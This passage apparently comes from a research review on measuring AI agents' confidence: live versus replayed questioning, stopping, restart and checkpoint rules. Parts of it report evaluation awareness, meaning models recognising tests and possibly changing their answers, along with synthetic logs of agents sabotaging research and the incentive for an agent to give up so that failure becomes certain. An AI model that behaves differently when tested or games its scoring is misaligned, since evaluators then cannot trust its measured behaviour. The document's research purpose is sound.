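A separate test used 500 synthetic logs of agents doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. Opus 4.5 said the earlier turns were not its own in 88% of cases. The test included no genuine runs of this kind for comparison, so the model may have been rejecting the behaviour without detecting that someone else had written the turns.

These tendencies could distort replayed estimates. If a model attributes failing runs to other agents and judges other agents' work more strictly, replay will lower its confidence more on failures than on successes. The model would then look better at spotting failure than it is while working. No experiment described here tests this directly, but researchers could ask the model for its estimate, then ask who produced the run, and check whether confidence is lower on the runs it attributes to other agents.

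Models rarely mention suspicious turns unprompted. Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue chat histories, most of which had one assistant turn replaced with text from another source. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. Inserted text can still affect a model that doesn't mention it. In another chat experiment, the researchers inserted an earlier answer that contradicted a stable preference of Opus 4.5, such as indie games over blockbusters. In 28% of these cases, the model returned to its own preference but didn't identify the earlier answer as foreign when asked. This could reflect the strength of the preference, because models were much less likely to resist inserted answers they agreed with.

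The prompt in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reduces one ambiguity by stating a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of the model's response. Without a stated probability, a model may say that it wrote the text because it considers tampering unlikely, even if the text looks odd. The prompt is for single responses, but researchers could adapt it to agents' runs.

### Whether models notice a test

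A model may also detect that it is being tested and change its answers. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), earlier research traced this recognition to cues including test-specific terms, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. Both live and replayed tests of agents can contain these cues; BAGEN's Warehouse prompt, for example, uses the word "evaluation".

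There is good evidence that models internally represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes on the models' activations to separate the two. The best probe for each model had an AUROC above 0.7. The signal was present before the models were trained to follow instructions and became clearer afterwards. However, a probe can detect information that doesn't influence the model's behaviour.

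*EvalDetectBench* (2026) contains 746 transcripts, of which 243 are agent runs. Each model reads transcripts and classifies them as tests or ordinary use. The test transcripts come from new runs by that model, so they reflect its own behaviour rather than that of the agent in an old log.

These studies measure whether a model recognizes a test, but not whether suspecting one makes it more or less confident. Researchers could find out by replaying the same run with and without the cues that suggest a test and comparing the model's confidence estimates. The result would also apply to live questioning, where the agent may know about the test from the start.

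### When the question changes the run

Questioning an agent during its run avoids having to rebuild the request from the log, but it can change the run, even before the first question. Barkan and colleagues told their agents at the start that they were being evaluated on their estimates, not their success.

Even under a proper scoring rule, this problem remains, because an agent can also improve its score by making the outcome more certain. An honest estimate of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while an honest 0% or 100% scores zero. The agent could get closer to certainty by testing its repair more thoroughly, which would help, or by giving up and making failure certain.

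The status message after every tool call could also affect the run. It asked for an estimate and reminded the agent how to declare that it had finished, so an agent that used all 70 calls would see the reminder 70 times. The reminders might lead some agents to submit earlier, and the repeated estimates might prompt others to check their work.

By the thirtieth call, the agent could see its own 29 earlier estimates, and it might treat a series of high ones as evidence that things were going well. The rising confidence of the Claude Sonnet models may therefore be partly due to the questioning. To test this, researchers could remove all questions and estimates from the recorded runs, then ask for one estimate separately at each of several steps. If confidence still rose, the earlier answers would not be needed to explain the rise. But the logged actions would still come from agents that had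 been questioned.

The final question was also worded differently from the others. It included a notice that the repository would now be tested, followed by a question about whether the edits had fixed the fault. Several Sonnet models discriminated better at this point, which could be due to a second look at their work or to the new wording. Using the earlier wording for the final question on half of the tasks would separate these explanations.

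Barkan and colleagues don't describe any matching runs without the questions, so their experiment can't show whether questioning changed the success rate. It may have, since asking shopping agents for progress estimates lowered their success in the RePro pilot. A fair control would use the same tasks, tools and limit on calls. It would also vary the opening instructions and the repeated questions separately, because either could change the agent's behaviour.

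Whether this effect is a flaw depends on what the test is for. If an operator plans to ask a deployed agent for its confidence after every call, the test needs to measure both the live estimates and any change in success caused by asking. If the deployed agent will work without interruption, a faithful replay represents it better.

### A branched experiment

To measure the difference between live and replayed estimates, researchers could split runs into branches at the same point:

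1. Let the agent work without questions until a step chosen in advance, such as step 10. Save the environment and the exact request, including any reasoning that the agent can still access.
2. Continue from that state in one branch without a question.
3. In another branch, ask for an estimate, keep the question and answer in the history, and continue.
4. Later, rebuild the history from the ordinary log, ask the same question and compare the answers.
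5. Compare the success rates and costs of the branches, leaving the tokens for the question and answer out of the cost of the task.

Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Mean estimate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Live question | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Replay, with outcomes from the branch without a question | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The agent would be overconfident by 25 points when asked live and by 12 points in the replay. With $c$ for the mean estimates and $s$ for the success rates, the difference between these gaps is

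$$(c_{\text{live}}-s_{\text{asked}})-(c_{\text{replay}}-s_{\text{unasked}})=(c_{\text{live}}-c_{\text{replay}})+(s_{\text{unasked}}-s_{\text{asked}})$$

Here, 8 of the 13 points come from different answers and 5 from the effect of the question on the run. Without the branches, a researcher couldn't separate the two causes.

If the replay uses the saved request, the answers should match apart from random variation. Any systematic difference would point to a change in the model or to information the provider keeps hidden. Replaying the ordinary log then shows how its omissions affect the estimate. Researchers could restore the missing parts one at a time to find out which matter.

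Another branch should insert a neutral message of the same length, to separate the effect of asking about success from the effect of interrupting the agent. Separate runs with a question at every step would measure the effect of repeated questioning, which a single question at step 10 can't do because the agent has no earlier estimates in its history.

Branching also reduces the number of runs needed. A comparison of unrelated runs needs about 1,570 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop from a 50% success rate at the 5% significance level. Suppose half of the saved points have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. Comparing two branches from each point removes the variation between points, so about 565 pairs would be enough if the question had a similar effect at every point.

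It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. Lin and colleagues leave live estimation to future work, Barkan and colleagues questioned agents only during their runs, and Kaddour and colleagues used separate assessors. Researchers studying prefix values already have tools to restore coding environments and continue runs from the middle. Comparing only the answers would take less computation, because a live study that saved its requests could do it with one additional model call per question and no further agent runs.

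## Judging stopping and other decisions from logged runs

A run's log shows what would have been saved and lost if a monitor had stopped the run at step 10, because it contains the rest of the run. It can't show how a second attempt would have ended if the monitor had restarted the agent at that step instead.

| Decision | What the log contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The outcome and cost of continuing | Nothing but the value of a success |
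| Accept or decline a task | The outcome of accepted tasks | The outcome of declined ones |
| Restart, or retry from an earlier step | The outcome of the original attempt | The outcomes of new attempts with the remaining budget |
| Ask for help | The run without help | The reply, and the run that follows it |
| Save a checkpoint | The time each step took | The time the agent would need to recover after a crash |

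Each logged run has only one outcome, so we can use logs to score a stopping rule over many runs, but not to tell whether a particular stop was wise. The score applies only if the agent doesn't see the monitor's questions, because seeing them could change how it acts.

### Stopping at the first "impossible"

In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues tested a rule that ends a run as soon as the estimator outputs "impossible". They report that the rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A false abort is an "impossible" output on a run that went on to succeed.

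| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False-abort rate | False aborts (Warehouse only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% | 183 (176) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% | 50 (50) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% | 76 (69) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% | 63 (61) |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% | 190 (189) |

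The Warehouse environment accounts for 545 of the 562 false aborts and more than half of the stopped runs. The rule stopped 92% of the failed runs in Warehouse, but the researchers had constructed those failures by setting targets and budgets that the logged run missed. In the other three environments, the rule stopped only a third of the failed runs (257 of 774), with 17 false aborts. This fits the finding that models recognise failure late.

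The SWE-bench test had no false aborts, which is encouraging for coding agents, but it covered only a sample of the prefixes, about 14% of those available for Qwen. A live monitor that checked after every turn would have more chances to catch a failing run early, but also more chances to stop a good one. Successful repairs that exceeded the token budget are also labeled "impossible", so stopping one might not count as a false abort even though it loses a working repair.

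The savings figures leave out the tokens used to query the estimator. On a long run, the estimator could read more tokens than an early stop saves. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the difference in price would be smaller than the difference in tokens.

### From false aborts per query to good runs lost

A run ends at the first "impossible", so every further query is another chance to lose a good run. If each query on a good run has a 5% chance of a false abort and the queries are independent, ten queries would stop

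$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

of the good runs.

Real queries aren't independent, because the same model reads nearly the same history each time. A run that looks hopeless after turn 4 will usually look hopeless after turn 5. Suppose one good run in ten looks bad enough that half its queries return "impossible", and the other good runs never get that answer. The rate per query is still 5%, but the rule now stops about 10% of the good runs. If the false aborts filled every query in a few good runs and never occurred in the others, the rule would stop only 5%.

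The share of good runs that a stopping rule cuts short can decide whether the rule is worth using. Suppose there are 100 runs of 15,000 tokens each, 60 of them would succeed, and a success is worth 30,000 tokens. Stopping all 40 failing runs halfway saves 300,000 tokens. If the rule also stops 5% of the good runs halfway, it loses 67,500 tokens after counting the tokens those runs no longer use, which leaves a net gain of 232,500. If it stops 40% of them, it loses 540,000, and the operator would be 240,000 tokens better off without the rule.

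Lin and colleagues don't report how many feasible runs the rule stopped, but their counts give a range. Warehouse has 64 feasible runs per model, with ten queries each, so GPT-5.2's 176 false aborts came from at least 18 runs and possibly all 64.

| Model | False aborts in Warehouse | Feasible runs stopped, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 176 | 18 to 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50 | 5 to 50 |
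| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 7 to 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 7 to 61 |
| Qwen3-235B | 189 | 19 to 64 |

GPT-5.2's token savings may be near their upper limit. It saved 90.9% of the tokens in failed Warehouse runs, exactly what the rule would save if each run had eleven equally long turns and was stopped after the first. Its macro-F1 after the first turn was 35.0%, the score a model would get by answering "impossible" for every run except one that was feasible. If GPT-5.2 answered this way, the rule also stopped 63 of the 64 feasible runs. The published totals aren't enough to confirm this, because turns may differ in length and a model that nearly always answered "feasible" would get the same macro-F1.

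The published rates and losses both look too low. The paper defines the false-abort rate as a share of prefixes from successful runs, but its Warehouse denominators are about 1,280, which is the number of all prefixes. Dividing by the 640 feasible prefixes would raise GPT-5.2's rate there from 13.8% to 27.5%. Qwen's false aborts must have affected at least 20 of its 444 runs across the four environments, a loss of at least 4.5 points, which is above the reported maximum of 4.2. Computing the share of successful runs that contain at least one "impossible" would settle the matter, and the existing logs are enough to do this.

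### Contracts with known outcomes

A log of accepted tasks can't show whether an agent was right to decline the others. For their contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues therefore tested the models on all the tasks separately. They then offered each model 512 sequences of nine coding contracts, with one dollar to gain or lose on each contract. The tasks came from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. The sequences covered every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all contracts were solvable. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit these two groups.

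For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in its context. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the solvable contracts and a share $b$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

$$\tfrac12(a-b)$$

A model that accepts everything earns nothing, and a perfect judge of its own ability earns 50 cents.

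All the models overestimated their chances, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose, although it had become no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. It could already tell them apart to some degree, but this made no difference while it accepted nearly every contract.

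To test whether the stated probabilities explained the decisions, the researchers grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far and found the probability cutoff in each group that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all decisions fell on the expected side of the cutoff. The cutoffs also implied that the models were risk-averse. With these stakes, a cutoff of 0.7 would mean that losing a dollar weighs about 2.3 times as much as gaining one.

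A high cutoff could also reflect a correction for overconfidence. A model that has learned that its estimates of 0.7 correspond to a true probability of 0.5 should accept only above 0.7, even if it is indifferent to risk. The data can't distinguish this correction from caution about money.

The pattern supports the researchers' conclusion that overconfidence, not irrational choice, kept profits down. But the model gave its estimate and decision in the same reply, so stating the estimate may have influenced the decision. A model that decides without stating a probability might follow its own estimate less closely. The tasks were also unusually clear-cut, since either all the models had solved a given task or all had failed it.

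### Changing the confidence and nothing else

If overconfidence causes bad decisions, correcting it should improve them. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested this on questions that require combining several facts. The agent could answer or retrieve more text, up to three times.

An ordinary log would contain only the retrievals that the agent chose to make. Chhikara instead prepared three batches of passages for each question and recorded the model's answer and confidence after zero, one, two and three batches. Any rule for when to answer can then replay the same four states, so the result of every choice is on record:

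1. If confidence is at least 0.7, give the current answer.
2. Otherwise, retrieve the next batch if one is left.
3. If none is left, abstain at a confidence of 0.3 or below, and refer the question elsewhere at anything between 0.3 and 0.7.

One replay used the stated confidence unchanged. The other first converted each stated value to the share of answers that were correct at that value, using a curve fitted on separate questions. Both replays used the same answers, passages and costs.

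The first number in each table cell is for stated confidence and the second is for corrected confidence. HotpotQA has 1,852 test questions and MuSiQue, the harder set, has 605.

| Model and question set | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those answered | Questions answered | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42.1%, 46.3% | 42.1%, 83.1% | 100%, 55.7% | 0.07, 2.44 |
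| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 70.7%, 78.7% | 70.9%, 89.0% | 99.6%, 88.5% | 0.44, 1.43 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 60.9%, 75.9% | 60.9%, 79.9% | 99.9%, 95.0% | 0.42, 1.40 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 15.9%, 3.3% | 15.9%, 45.5% | 99.7%, 7.3% | 0.26, 2.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 45.6%, 28.9% | 49.9%, 80.3% | 91.4%, 36.0% | 1.16, 2.59 |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 41.7%, 38.8% | 43.7%, 59.5% | 95.4%, 65.3% | 1.10, 2.14 |

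With corrected confidence, a larger share of the agent's answers were correct in all six cases. The agent also retrieved more and answered fewer questions, and on MuSiQue it gave fewer correct answers overall. The correction curve preserves the order of the confidences, so using it has nearly the same effect on when the agent answers as raising the cutoff on the stated confidences.

Whether GPT-OSS does better with stated or corrected confidence depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. On MuSiQue, it gives 45.6 right and 45.8 wrong answers per hundred questions with stated confidence, and 28.9 right and 7.1 wrong with corrected confidence. Stated confidence does better if wrong answers carry no penalty. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, stated confidence has a net score of about zero per hundred questions and corrected confidence has about 22, before subtracting anything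 for the extra retrievals.

The correction also stopped helping as the agent read more. Chhikara fitted the curve to answers given before any retrieval, where it cut Mistral's ECE from 44.2 to 2.5 percentage points. After three retrievals, the same curve raised Mistral's ECE from 15.4 to 23.0 points, and it raised the ECE of the other two models too. A curve fitted to estimates made before a run may therefore worsen the calibration of estimates made later in the run.

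### When another retrieval, or a request for help, is worth its cost

Even perfectly calibrated confidence would leave part of the decision open. It gives the chance that the current answer is right, but the agent also needs to know how far another retrieval would raise that chance. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, write the rule for a single optional retrieval as

$$\gamma\,p_{\text{ret}}\ge p_{\text{da}}$$

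where $p_{\text{da}}$ is the chance of being right when answering directly, $p_{\text{ret}}$ the chance after retrieval, and $\gamma$ the share of the reward that remains after paying for it. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a 50% chance of being right now, the agent should retrieve if the new text would raise its chance to 80% ($0.9\times0.8=0.72$). It should answer at once if the text would raise it only to 55% ($0.9\times0.55=0.495$). Its confidence is the same in both cases.

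In Chhikara's recordings, one more batch of passages changed a wrong answer to a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer to a wrong one 3.6% of the time, so retrieval helps on average. Always retrieving three times gave more correct answers than either version of the rule for every model and question set. These averages don't show which questions would benefit. The prepared passages also included the ones that contain the answer, so a real search engine would probably help less. A live agent also writes its own queries, so an early choice could change everything it reads afterwards, which can't happen when the passages are fixed.

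Asking for help is a similar decision, with a person in place of the search engine. The log of an unaided run gives evidence of the chance of success without help, but estimating the chance with help requires runs in which somebody replies. Chhikara didn't carry out the referrals, so they are neither credited as correct nor penalized, and the results can't show whether the agent referred the right questions. A log can show that an agent asked for help in runs that later failed, but some of those runs may have failed even with help, and some requests in successful runs may have saved time.

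### Restarting a failing run

Shen and colleagues, who measured prefix values for coding agents, used the same data to study restarts. A restart makes sense if a fresh attempt with the remaining steps is more likely to succeed than the current one. They estimate the chance for a fresh attempt from the eight original runs of the task, as the share that succeeded within $b$ steps:

$$\hat R(x,b)=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathbf 1[\,Y_i=1,\;T_i\le b\,]$$

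Here $Y_i$ is the outcome of run $i$ on task $x$ and $T_i$ is its length. The rule restarts the agent at the first step where this share exceeds the prefix value by at least 0.10. In one run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, no continuation from step 19 succeeded, although six of the eight original runs had solved the task. The researchers then restarted the agent eight times with the remaining 81 steps, and seven attempts succeeded.

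They first compared several rules by calculation, using the 47 failed runs with measured curves. Expected success is calculated for a random run of the same tasks, including runs that succeed without a restart.

| Rule | Failed runs restarted | Mean step | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restart | 0 | – | 0.44 |
| Restart when a fresh attempt looks better by 0.10 | 30 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Restart at the largest drop in prefix value | 47 | 29 | 0.56 |
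| Restart at the certified point of no return | 47 | 43 | 0.53 |
| Restart where a judge model marks a mistake | 34 to 46 | 19 to 44 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Always restart at step 10 | 47 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Always restart at step 50 | 43 | 50 | 0.05 |

The fixed rules do badly because they also restart runs that would have succeeded, and because a fresh attempt from step 50 rarely has enough steps left. Using the GPT-6 judges' labels to decide when to restart would also restart runs that would have succeeded, because the judges mark mistakes in most successful runs.

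Shen and colleagues assume that the three rules based on prefix values never restart a successful run. They measured curves only for failed runs, so they couldn't check this assumption. Restarting a successful run loses about half a success on these tasks, so the gain from 0.44 to 0.57 would disappear if the rule restarted a little more than half of the successful runs. For the weaker agent, the same rule gained only 0.05 even under this assumption.

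The researchers then actually restarted the agent, with eight fresh runs for each of the 30 trajectories that had a restart point. Of these 240 runs, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% if the original attempts had continued. The 95% interval for the result minus the prediction is −15 to +4 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the shortfall, but there is also a reason to expect one.

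### Why the chosen restart points looked too good

A rule that picks the points where a restart looks best will also pick points where the estimates overstate the benefit of restarting. Suppose a fresh attempt and a continuation both have a 50% chance of success, and a researcher measures each with eight runs. The fresh attempts will have more successes about 40% of the time. In those cases, restarting will look better by 24 percentage points on average, although it has no real advantage. The actual rule checks each step in turn and picks the first gap that is large enough, so it has many chances to pick a gap caused by noise.

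The clearest cases are the 13 trajectories where the rule restarts at step 0. The agent hasn't done anything yet, so a fresh attempt and a continuation are the same, and any measured gap between them is noise. The paper doesn't split its published results by restart point, but doing so separates these cases from the rest.

| Restart point | Trajectories | Chance if continued | Predicted after restart | Observed after restart |
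|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 13 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Later | 17 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| All | 30 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Restarting at step 0 gave no benefit, as expected. After step 0, fresh attempts did slightly better than predicted and about twice as well as continuing. Their true advantage over continuing is probably somewhat smaller, because the rule also tends to select steps where the measured success rate of continuing was low by chance.

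The restarts at step 0 also inflate the comparison on paper, accounting for 44% of the successes that the rule adds to the failed runs. Getting that benefit would require knowing before the first action which runs would fail. Researchers can avoid the noise by choosing restart points with one set of runs and measuring the gain with another, as in the test with the 240 fresh runs. To test the rule as a live policy, they would also have to apply it to runs that would succeed without it.

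### Deciding when to save a checkpoint

Even the times recorded in logs can be misleading. A common way to value a checkpoint, a saved copy of the work so far, is to add up the time spent on the work it protects. This assumes the agent would need the same time to redo that work after a crash.

*RippleCP* tests the assumption with paired branches. One branch saves a checkpoint at a chosen step, the other doesn't, and both fail at the same later point. In each branch, the agent then works to recover until the task's hidden tests pass or it reaches a limit. The checkpoint's value is the difference in recovery time between the branches, minus the time needed to save it. The experiment ran 53 pairs on 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. The results below come from the ten tasks where the recovered work passed the tests.

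| Checkpoint | Logged time of the protected work | Time actually saved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 156.5 s | 100.0 s | 72.4 to 131.1 s |
| Second, one step later | 41.8 s | −1.1 s | −9.5 to 8.4 s |

The second checkpoint saved no measurable time, although an estimate based on the log would put the saving at 41.8 seconds. A recovering agent solves the remaining problem again, possibly by a shorter route, instead of repeating its logged steps.

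The agent's own judgement was no better a guide to how much time a checkpoint would save after a crash. It had rated the importance of each step without being asked about recovery, and for first checkpoints these ratings correlated negatively with the measured savings (−0.58, $p=0.08$). With ten tasks, this could be chance, and importance to the task isn't the same as time saved. The number of tool calls in the protected step predicted the savings well (correlation 0.85, $p=0.003$).

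The runs were also only three or four steps long, and the first step accounted for 74% of the work, so the second checkpoint could protect little additional work. Later checkpoints could be much more useful on tasks with several steps that take a lot of work, such as long software builds.
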